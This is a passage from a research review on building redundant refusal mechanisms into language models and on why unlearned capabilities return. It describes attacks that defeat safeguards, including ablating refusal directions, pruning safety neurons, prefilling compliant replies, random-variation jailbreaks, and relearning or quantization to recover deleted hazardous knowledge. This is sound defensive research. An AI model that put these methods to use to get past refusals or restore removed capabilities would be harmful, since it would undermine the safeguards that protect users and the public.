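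Attackers can also keep trying. If three mechanisms have a 0.001 probability of all failing together on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.9% chance in 7,200. Coalson and Hong report an attack that tries random variations of the same request. Llama2-7B gave harmful answers to 1% of the plain requests, but to 98% when the attack could try up to 7,200 variations of each.

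Real attempts aren't independent either. Gemma2-2B complied with 74% of requests within 1,200 variations. If every attempt on every request were equally likely to succeed, that figure would have passed 99.9% by 7,200 variations, but it leveled off at 82%. The model refused some requests in every variation and complied with others early, a difference that an average failure rate per attempt doesn't show.

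An attacker can also choose a kind of fault that the developers didn't plan for. Coalson and Hong's retrained Llama3-8B model kept refusing when they ablated the ten directions used in its training. But it gave harmful answers to 17% of prompts when they ablated a single direction found in a separate search, and to between 83.5% and 87.5% when they supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The training had given the model backups against one kind of damage, but supplying the opening words bypassed them.

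Random tests are just as misleading for capability removal. A developer might delete nine of ten copies of some hazardous knowledge and find that ordinary questions no longer bring it out, but an attacker needs only the tenth copy to recover it.

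## Can training give a wanted behavior reliable backups?

Ordinary refusal training changes a model very little once it refuses the harmful prompts in its training data. One mechanism is enough to refuse those prompts, so training often produces the single weak point described earlier. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the same weakness in twelve models, where removing each model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plainly worded harmful requests.

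Three methods from 2026 try to create backups deliberately. Each disables the mechanism a model currently uses to refuse and trains the model to refuse without it. Two of them then look for the mechanism that has taken over and disable that too. The methods disable these mechanisms only during training, so all of them are active in the finished model.

### Ten rounds of blocked directions

Coalson and Hong call their ten-round training, introduced earlier, fail-closed alignment. Each round has three steps.

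The first is to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The researchers begin with the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then adjust this direction until adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

Next they block the new direction along with all the earlier ones. Subtracting them one after another wouldn't work, because the directions can overlap. Take an activation of (2, 1) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the first leaves (0, 1), but subtracting the second then gives (−0.48, 0.64), which contains some of the first direction again. The researchers therefore compute a set of directions at right angles to one another that spans the same space. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, they replace every activation h, at every layer and position,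 with

h − QQᵀh.

In the last step, they train the model to refuse harmful prompts while the directions are blocked. For a harmful prompt x and a refusal y, the loss is

L_safe = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier words of y, directions blocked).

This loss is small only if the model makes the refusal likely without using any blocked direction. A model could achieve that by refusing everything, so a second loss applies to harmless prompts, with nothing blocked. It is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the trained model's, summed over the answer. The full objective is

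L = L_safe + λ L_harmless,

and the researchers set λ to 1.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 4,500 were ordinary instructions and 200 came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. For most models, the original version generated all the answers, so that training wouldn't also change the model's style.

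The harmless prompts were essential. With λ set to 0, Gemma2-2B answered only 41% of harmless requests. Raising λ to 2 increased this to 94.5%, but the average success rate of four strong attacks also rose, from 0.1% to 1.8%.

### Fewer successful attacks, more refusals

Coalson and Hong tested five chat models against six kinds of jailbreak. After training, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests. The results for each model were as follows:

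| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, fail-closed | Attack success, best other method | XSTest requests answered, original | XSTest requests answered, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 94% | 96% |

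The average for Gemma2-9B hides a large gap. One attack, which scrambles the order of the words, still succeeded on 21.5% of prompts.

The 88.5% figure also combines two different results. The trained models answered 97.5% of ordinary instructions, almost the same as before. But they answered only 80% of the XSTest requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, down from 92%. Each model was tested on only 50 of these requests, so a difference of a few points means little. The trained models' XSTest scores may also be too high, because the training data included other prompts from the same benchmark. In a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, training cut average attack success from 46.0% to 1.9% and raised the share of XSTest requests answered from 94% to 100%.

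The researchers compared their method with four other kinds of training. Augmented refusal training uses examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. CAT and LAT search for small distortions that make the model give harmful answers, then train it to resist them. CAT distorts the vectors that represent the input, and LAT distorts activations deeper in the network. DeepRefusal, the method most similar to fail-closed alignment, removes a single refusal direction at random layers and positions.

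| Method | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered | Forward and backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 77.8% | 1 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 70.5% | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% | 1 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 77.6% | 11 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% | about 2 |

Fail-closed alignment leads LAT by only 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. LAT does almost as well without building separate refusal directions, so low attack success alone is weak evidence for redundancy. Fail-closed alignment has clearer advantages in that its models answer more harmless requests and it needs much less computation than LAT.

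Blocking the earlier directions seems to help. When the researchers blocked only the newest direction in Gemma2-2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often as when they blocked the earlier ones too.

### Spreading refusal across neurons

The other two methods disable neurons instead of directions. They are meant to counter attacks in which someone with access to a model's weights finds the neurons most important for refusal and disables them.

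Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose Distributed Safety Alignment in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. They first estimate how much silencing a neuron would raise the loss on refusals. The estimate is −a × g, where a is the neuron's activation and g is the rate at which the loss changes with a. If a is 2.0 and g is −0.3, silencing the neuron should raise the loss by about 0.6.

They keep the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons switched off throughout training. They also apply dropout to the rest, silencing a random 15% at each step, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. They train the model on refusals of 2,000 harmful prompts and on ordinary answers to harmless ones.

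Suppose refusal has total support of 10. If a single neuron supplies it all, dropout sometimes removes everything. If 100 neurons supply 0.1 each, the total hardly changes. The size of the fluctuation is

√(p/(1 − p) × Σc²),

where p is the dropout rate and c is each neuron's contribution. With p = 0.15, this gives 4.2 for the single neuron and 0.42 for the hundred. Low support costs more than high support gains, so training favors the arrangement with smaller fluctuations. That arrangement also resists pruning, since deleting any ten of the hundred neurons removes only a tenth of the support.

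In the main test, the researchers deleted about 3,700 neurons, chosen anew for each model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of 313 harmful prompts that drew harmful answers fell from 89% to 3%. Across nine text models, it was never above 12%. Over-refusal barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.0%, and LLaMA-3.2-3B refused 3.6%, up from 3.2%.

The search for the important neurons took about a minute and a half. Training then took 14.6 minutes and used 61 gigabytes of memory. It adds no overhead when the model runs.

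Attack success is a poor guide to how many neurons to disable. With only 1,000 disabled, the trained Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers in the main test, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. With 8,000 disabled, it answered all the harmless requests.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that runs while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task. For each layer, the researchers train a simple classifier on the layer's activations to tell 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones. They treat the 5% of neurons with the largest positive weights as safety neurons and repeat the search every 200 steps.

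The safety loss has three parts. The first trains the model to refuse harmful prompts with its safety neurons on, and the second trains it to refuse with them off. The third is the KL divergence between the model's predictions in these two conditions. When the gradient of this loss conflicts with the gradient from the model's other task, the method picks one of the two at random and removes the part that opposes the other.

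NeuronGuard reduced the success rate of an attack on safety neurons from 89% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 83% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 2% in Falcon3-7B. In a test with a movie-review task, the success rate of each of five kinds of jailbreak fell to 1% or less. The repeated search was important, as the neuron attack on Llama succeeded 29% of the time when Gao and colleagues chose the neurons only once.

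The loss of accuracy varies with the task. Llama's accuracy at classifying movie reviews fell from 93% to 92%, but Qwen's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 65% to 58%. More frequent searches also made training slower. Fine-tuning on the movie reviews took 829 seconds with a search every 200 steps and 2,628 seconds with one every 50. Gao and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which these accuracy scores can miss because a model can classify movie reviews accurately and still refuse harmless questions about chemistry.

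The two studies disagree about how much disabling neurons contributes. Xie and colleagues found that plain refusal training and partial versions of their method reduced harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 279 of the 313 prompts to between 21 and 38. The full method reduced them to 9, so most of the improvement didn't require the full combination. Gao and colleagues found that refusal training alone lowered attack success only from 89% to 71%. Training with the neurons disabled but without the KL term did slightly worse, at 78%. The studies used different attacks, models and training methods. For example, Xie and colleagues updated about three-quarters of the parameters, while Gao and colleagues trained a small set of added ones. But disabling neurons alone isn't enough to explain the result in either study.

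### Varying the wording of refusals

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that refusal becomes concentrated along one direction partly because the training answers are repetitive.

When a model learns to begin a refusal with a particular token, the gradient at its last layer is

g = −w + (average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities),

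where w is the vector for the desired token. If every refusal starts with "I", the term −w is the same for every harmful prompt. Training then pushes all the activations in a similar direction, whatever the prompt is about.

Labunets measures this concentration by "stable rank". Any matrix has a set of main directions and a strength s for each, with s₁ the largest. Its stable rank is

(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁².

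The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along a single direction and 16 if they are spread equally over 16 directions. For the opening tokens of a set of refusals, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. Eighty refusals have a stable rank of 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings. If half begin with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the rest are.

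Labunets tested the effect on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals. Each training set used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens across its refusals. Labunets trained a separate copy of the model on each set and stopped when the copy first refused at least 60% of the questions. As the openings became more varied, the stable rank of the activations rose, and ablating one refusal direction removed fewer refusals.

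Changing the training answers would be an easy way to make refusal more robust, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used one small model and short lists of English prompts, and Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions. Labunets also thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defense.

The result raises a concern about NeuronGuard, which trains every refusal toward one fixed sentence. This training might spread refusal over many neurons while keeping it along one direction. Gao and colleagues did not test removing a refusal direction.

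Xie and colleagues tested their training method by removing one refusal direction from each model, and the method failed in one of the two. With the direction removed, the trained Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 289 of the 313 prompts, compared with 299 for the original model. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, training reduced the number from 133 to 17. Refusal in the trained Qwen model survived the loss of thousands of neurons but still depended on one direction shared by the remaining neurons.

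### How independent are the new mechanisms?

Coalson and Hong describe their directions as causally independent, but their training procedure guarantees much less. It accepts a new direction of length 1 if a component as small as 0.00001 lies outside the space spanned by the earlier ones. Two directions one degree apart easily pass this test, though anything that suppresses one would almost certainly suppress the other.

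Their experiments give stronger evidence. When they added the ten directions one at a time to harmless prompts in Llama3-8B, three of them each made the model refuse more than 90% of the prompts. But Joad and colleagues found that adding any of eleven directions had nearly the same effect in ordinary models, so this test can't show whether the directions act through separate mechanisms or all trigger the same one.

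The best evidence is the result described earlier, in which the model kept refusing almost every harmful prompt with all ten directions ablated. The model must have had another way to refuse, but nobody has identified it, and the result doesn't show that each of the ten directions could produce refusals without the others. The last five were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds produced mechanisms that don't correspond to any direction.

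Each jailbreak also weakened all five active directions, which points to a partly shared cause. One attack weakened each of them by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the remaining three by 25% to 45%. Refusal survived because no attack eliminated all five.

The training data is another shared cause, since all ten rounds use the same 5,000 harmful prompts and so leave the same gaps. Using different prompts in each round might help, but the researchers didn't try it.

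The neuron methods make weaker claims. Xie and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't guarantee fully independent routes. Gao and colleagues prove that NeuronGuard lowers an upper limit on attack success, but they assume independence to do so. If an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α, the chance of exploiting at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ˢ.

Disabling a share ρ of them replaces s with (1 − ρ)s. With α = 0.1, s = 20 and ρ = 0.8, the chance falls from 88% to 34%. Neurons that learned refusal from the same examples are unlikely to fail independently. The proof also assumes that the disabled neurons stay disabled during the attack, but they are active in the finished model. The case for NeuronGuard therefore rests on its experiments.

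### Adaptive attackers and later training

Coalson and Hong reran three of their six jailbreaks as adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each trained model and adjusts the attack to it. After 7,200 tries, the random-variation attack described earlier succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama2-7B, down from 98%, and on 12% of requests to Gemma2-2B, down from 82%. DeepRefusal did better on Gemma2-2B, where the attack succeeded on 8% of requests.

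Attacks that supply the opening words of a compliant answer were harder to resist. They succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the five models, down from 49.6% before training. Most of the remaining weakness was in the Llama models, and the success rate never exceeded 5.5% for the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B.

The obvious adaptive attack on the neuron methods is to prune, find the neurons that have taken over the pruned neurons' function, and prune again. Xie and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful answers rose from 3% after the first round to 12% after the second and stayed there after the third, by which time the attack had deleted more than 10,000 neurons. Gao and colleagues pruned for five rounds, and the rate of harmful answers reached 9%. When they looked for safety neurons with a more flexible classifier than the one used in training, the rate reached 5%.

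These models mostly withstand repeated damage of the kind they trained on, but their protection against other kinds is uneven. Training against the loss of directions gave some protection against the loss of neurons. In three of the four original models, Coalson and Hong could delete enough safety neurons to raise attack success to 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. In the trained models, reaching the same attack success rate lowered accuracy by about 19%. The Qwen result shows that training against the loss of neurons may not protect against the loss of a direction.

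None of these studies tested whether the backups survive later fine-tuning. This is a serious gap, because developers keep updating their models and anyone with the weights can train them further.

There is some indirect evidence on whether backups survive further training. Directions that Coalson and Hong found in early rounds were often still active and effective after the last round. But the later rounds were all refusal training, which is the kind most likely to preserve them. NeuronGuard runs during ordinary fine-tuning, but its safety loss is active the whole time. Gao and colleagues found that the gradient for the ordinary task opposed the safety gradient in a large share of steps, so the same fine-tuning without the safety loss might gradually weaken refusal.

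In the released versions of OLMo-2 1B, Labunets found a working refusal direction after the first stage of fine-tuning. Later stages hardly changed the direction, but ablating it after those stages removed more refusals. The stages differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what made refusal more fragile.

Retesting the backups after an update, as suggested earlier, would settle the question if the update included no safety examples.

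### From refusal to honesty

Refusal is unusually well suited to this kind of training. Refusals are short and easy to recognize, so researchers can write thousands of examples and check the results automatically. A model is also supposed to refuse only certain prompts, so researchers can change its behavior on those prompts and keep it the same on all others.

Honesty has neither advantage. An honest answer depends on the question and on what the model knows. Honesty should also apply to every prompt, so there is no separate set of prompts on which to train the model to keep its old behavior. Training on correct answers may teach the model facts without making it more willing to report what it knows. If the people or programs grading the answers can't recognize a convincing lie, the training could create a backup for sounding honest rather than being honest.

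It's also less clear what to disable. In the experiments on true and false statements described earlier, one or two neurons accounted for much of the model's verdict. Blocking them would impair the model's ability to tell what is true, which it needs in order to be honest. If the model recovered, it might only have found a second way to work out the answer, which would be a backup for a capability rather than for honesty.

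Xie and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on one version of the test rose from 46.5% to 52.0% after their training. But ordinary safety training raised it to 51.8%, so the measures meant to create redundancy made almost no difference to the score. The researchers also didn't disable anything responsible for truthful answers, so the score doesn't show whether truthfulness has a backup.

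Labunets says it is unclear whether concepts other than refusal have the same geometry. Even if they do, varying the opening words would probably help less with honesty, because honest answers already begin in many different ways.

### If the protected behavior is wrong

Backups preserve a behavior whether or not it is the right one. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about drug doses, protects the refusal with several backups, and later learns that the refusals keep patients from getting help. Suppressing the primary mechanism would no longer be enough to stop the refusals, because the backups could still produce them.

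Coalson and Hong ran into a small version of this problem. The original Llama2-7B already refused 28% of the XSTest requests. Their second loss, a KL penalty, keeps a model close to its original behavior on harmless prompts, so it would have reinforced these mistaken refusals. They dropped the penalty for this model and trained it directly on example answers, using ones from Llama3-8B for the XSTest prompts. Even so, the trained model refused 54% of the XSTest requests in the final test.

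The experiments also suggest that a protected behavior could be much harder to remove. Xie and colleagues deleted the most important refusal neurons in Qwen2.5-7B until refusal had weakened to a set level, which took 183 deletions in the original model and 8,004 in the protected one. A developer who wanted to correct a mistaken refusal by deleting neurons would face the same obstacle as an attacker. Finding the cause of the mistake would be harder too, because disabling any one part of the model would change little.

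Retraining is the more natural remedy, but nobody has measured whether backups make it harder. If they do, the developer will have more trouble correcting a mistake. Otherwise, anyone with the weights of an openly released model could also train the protected behavior away.

Unlike an outside attacker, a developer can keep the version of the model from just before the backups were added, correct the behavior there, and repeat the protective training, which took Xie and colleagues about 15 minutes. But going back would discard any later training, which could be months of work, and wouldn't correct copies that other people have already downloaded.

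## Why do removed capabilities come back?

Developers who try to delete a capability can usually make a model fail questions about the unwanted material, but a little further training often brings the answers back. One possible reason is that the model has spare copies of the knowledge. There are at least two others, and few experiments can tell all of them apart.

### How unlearning changes a model

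Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set. It minimizes

L = −L_forget + αL_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction losses on the two sets and α sets the importance of the retained material. With α = 0, the method is called gradient ascent.

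Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it can wreck the whole model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as it takes effect. If r is the current probability of an unwanted answer divided by its original probability, NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ).

This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before.

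Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles activations inside the network. It minimizes

a|h_forget − cu|² + b|h_retain − h_original|²,

where a and b are weights. The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text toward cu, a random direction u multiplied by a fixed number c. The second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the model reads about, say, virology.

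*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlearning by scrambling activations has much the same effect as unlearning by raising the loss. Under the paper's assumptions, a small random disturbance with variance μ raises the expected loss by about (μ/2) × tr(H), where H measures how sharply the loss curves around the original activations. The paper concludes that these methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge. In its experiments, a single word from the forget set could make an unlearned model mishandle an otherwise ordinary question, as if unlearning had turned the word into a trigger.

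None of these formulas measures whether the information is still in the weights. They only reward the model for failing to use it.

### Why a low score isn't enough

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. In the language of information theory,

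I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the information that one carries about the other. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" doesn't meet this standard, but it can pass a test that looks only at its answers.

In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether twenty published methods could remove invented personal details that they had trained into models' weights. They ran the models as tool-using agents and checked their reasoning, tool calls and summaries as well as their answers. No method demonstrably removed the details. A method that trains the model to refuse withstood their attempts to extract the details, but they could not verify that the details were gone. The only approach that achieved selective forgetting works by garbling the model's input.

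### Using some deleted facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger designed a way to test whether a model still holds unlearned facts without teaching it those facts again. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and tried to remove them all from Llama 3 8B through unlearning. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the 628 facts gave no clue to the other 157, any real recovery had to come from information still in the weights.

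They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept the loss of accuracy on retained material to 5% or less. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the deleted facts.

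The 88% recovery rate is a share of the original model's accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. The questions had four options, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, that guessing score would count as a recovery rate of 42%, and a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. About 79% of the accuracy above chance would then have returned, which is still most of the knowledge.

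Facts learned more recently were easier to remove. The researchers taught the model randomly generated birthdays and then tried to delete them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have left very little of the information in the model. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

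### Do newer methods hold up better?

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the original scored 65.1%:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other deleted facts | MMLU |
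|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of MLP layers toward being orthogonal to their original values. CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most. CIR removes these directions from the gradient, and MCU removes them from the activations before calculating the loss.

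Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change along them. Their theory treats the network as approximately linear and predicts that

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it will reverse only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. As a check, the researchers removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones. Accuracy after retraining was then 37.6% instead of 31.6%, so the choice of directions matters.

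With the best combination, the model scored 26.4% on the biology questions after retraining, which is close to chance and down from 64.0% originally. The vulnerability Deeb and Roger found is therefore not inevitable, at least for this attack. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether jailbreaks or quantization would recover more.

Another approach is to delete weights by setting them to zero. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) do this to weights that matter much more for the unwanted text than for the retained text. They reason that training on retained text can hardly change a weight if that text hardly activates the weight's input, because the weight's gradient is proportional to that input. The protection is weaker against an attacker who also has some of the unwanted text.

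The researchers tested this harder case in Llama-3.2-1B, using TOFU and scoring how much of the deleted answers the model could reproduce. After retraining on a mixture of deleted and retained text, the score rose from 0.105 to 0.742 for RMU but only from 0.055 to 0.104 for pruning. The pruned model also lost much of its usefulness, scoring 0.384 on utility compared with 0.561 for the RMU model.

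In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained material didn't restore it. But 42.9% is still well above chance, so the capability was only partly removed, and pruning also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### A deleted fact returns after other deletions

The probability a model gives to a deleted fact can also rise without any retraining. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, 2026) tested an editing method called AI Engram, which calculates the part of the weights that carries a concept and subtracts it. Schessl deleted the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then one fact about the Colosseum and one about insulin.

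In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower answer was 0.05 before any deletion and 8.91 after the first. Deleting the Colosseum fact then lowered it to 5.21, and deleting the insulin fact lowered it to 4.85. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose further after the Colosseum deletion, then fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin deletion. The effect was weak in TinyLlama-1.1B, where the loss changed by only about 0.3. The fact was barely present in that model before any edits, when the loss was already about 6.0.

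A loss of L corresponds to an average probability of e^−L for each token of the answer. In Qwen2-0.5B, that probability fell from 95% to 0.013% and then rose 58-fold to 0.8%, but the model was still very unlikely to give the right answer.

The increase may not reflect returning knowledge. A model choosing at random from Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.9, so a loss of 13.20 means the edit had made the right answer less likely than a random token. Part of the later fall in loss could come from this suppression weakening. The measurements also cover only the right answers, so they don't show whether wrong cities became more likely too.

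Schessl ran each sequence once, on six facts and three small models, and didn't trace the mechanism. The order of edits also mattered. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Colosseum fact was 0.85 after deleting the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts in one order and 6.50 after deleting them in the reverse order. These results still justify repeating a deletion test after every later edit. Companies would often need to do this because deletion requests usually arrive one after another. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current methods aren't ready to handle such successive requests.

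### Masking, a surviving copy or fresh learning

A removed capability can return because unlearning only blocked its path to the output, or because unlearning destroyed one copy and a redundant copy survived. Unlearning may also have erased the knowledge, and the model then relearned it quickly with help from related knowledge.

Researchers can test for fresh learning by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors, whom it could not have known. The questions apparently contain patterns that help a model guess, and without a control this improvement could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

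Where researchers have run such a control, fresh learning explains little of the recovery. In the TOFU experiment by Chen and colleagues, the score for RMU rose to 0.742, while a model that had never learned about the deleted authors went from 0.064 to only 0.071. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in image classifiers. After unlearning, training on retained images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%, but a model trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%.

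The evidence for masking is stronger. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and recovered much of the deleted knowledge by emphasizing keywords in the prompt, without changing the weights. Quantization can also reactivate deleted knowledge, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, even though rounding the weights adds no knowledge. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which RMU had reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised accuracy to 62.4%, although five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

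An experiment by Deeb and Roger shows that masking knowledge can look much like removing it. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, even though the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

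A surviving copy of a capability is harder to identify. If it could still affect the output after unlearning, the model would keep answering correctly. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the answer however many copies support it, so a low score means that the remaining copies aren't producing the answer either. A redundant copy can explain a later recovery only if unlearning masked it too, or if it was dormant and needed some further change to become active. Masking and redundancy can occur in the same model.

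The following observations would help separate the three explanations:

| Observation | Masked original | Surviving copy | Fresh learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never had the knowledge gains as much from the same retraining | No | No | Yes |
| The knowledge can return without new information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablating the original components after recovery removes the knowledge again | Yes | No | Only if the model relearned it there |
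| Ablating the suspected copy before retraining prevents most of the recovery | No | Yes | No |

For the last two tests, researchers need to know which components carried the knowledge. They also need to ablate equally important components elsewhere for comparison, since general damage could slow relearning too.

None of these recovery studies reports the last test, though *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) comes closest. It pruned neurons that represented particular concepts in models trained to label names in text, then retrained the models until they performed as well as before. Afterward, other neurons represented the concepts. These neurons might have held spare copies before the pruning, or they might have learned the concepts during retraining.

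The recovery experiments mainly show that knowledge remains after unlearning. They provide little evidence of how many copies there are, so the case for redundancy rests on indirect evidence, such as the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts. Redundancy could also explain why facts from pretraining are harder to remove than newly taught birthdays, because many of those facts recur in the training data and the model may store them in more places. Deeb and Roger suggest instead that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse.

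Deeb and Roger's retraining test could also miss some redundancy. They warn that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. A low recovery rate would then not show that the facts had been removed.

### When deletion damages what should remain

Entanglement makes it hard to eliminate both masked knowledge and spare copies by unlearning more aggressively. The unwanted knowledge shares directions or parameters with knowledge that developers want to keep.

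*SCOPE* (2026) proves a version of this limit for classifiers. If a method erases the same directions from every input, the angles between the forgotten and retained directions determine the best possible trade-off. With one direction of each kind, separated by an angle θ, erasing the forgotten direction removes a fraction cos²θ of the retained direction's squared strength. The loss is zero at 90 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees and 75% at 30 degrees. A method can avoid this loss by erasing only when it detects unwanted input, but the knowledge then remains available whenever detection fails. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a related trade-off for image generators between making a deletion robust and preserving other concepts.

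Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of entanglement directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia articles. They steered what each model learned about biology into a small group of parameters for part of its training, and varied the size of that part between models. This steering made biology less entangled with other subjects. They then tried to delete biology from every model with the same three methods.

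At an equal level of forgetting, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge under two unlearning methods, including RMU. Under the third, the damage was lower by a factor of 1.3, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training may have changed other things besides entanglement. Even so, the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as the cause.

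Because of entanglement, deleting material can also damage knowledge that seems unrelated to it. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of entities, such as people, companies and medical terms, whose internal representations overlapped strongly in at least one layer. They deleted one member of each pair and tested the model on the other. In one example, the model answered "What is Nintendo?" with a string of repeated words after the entity paired with Nintendo was deleted.

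Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Across two models, three subject areas and two unlearning methods, the average score fell by 0.331 for the overlapping entities and by 0.082 for unrelated ones. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered the overlapping entities' score by only 0.052. The researchers matched the number of deletions but not how thoroughly each deletion worked, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of overlap.

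An attacker could target one entity by requesting the deletion of harmless entities that overlap with it. The overlap is hard to detect from the names, since the paired labels had hardly any letter sequences in common.

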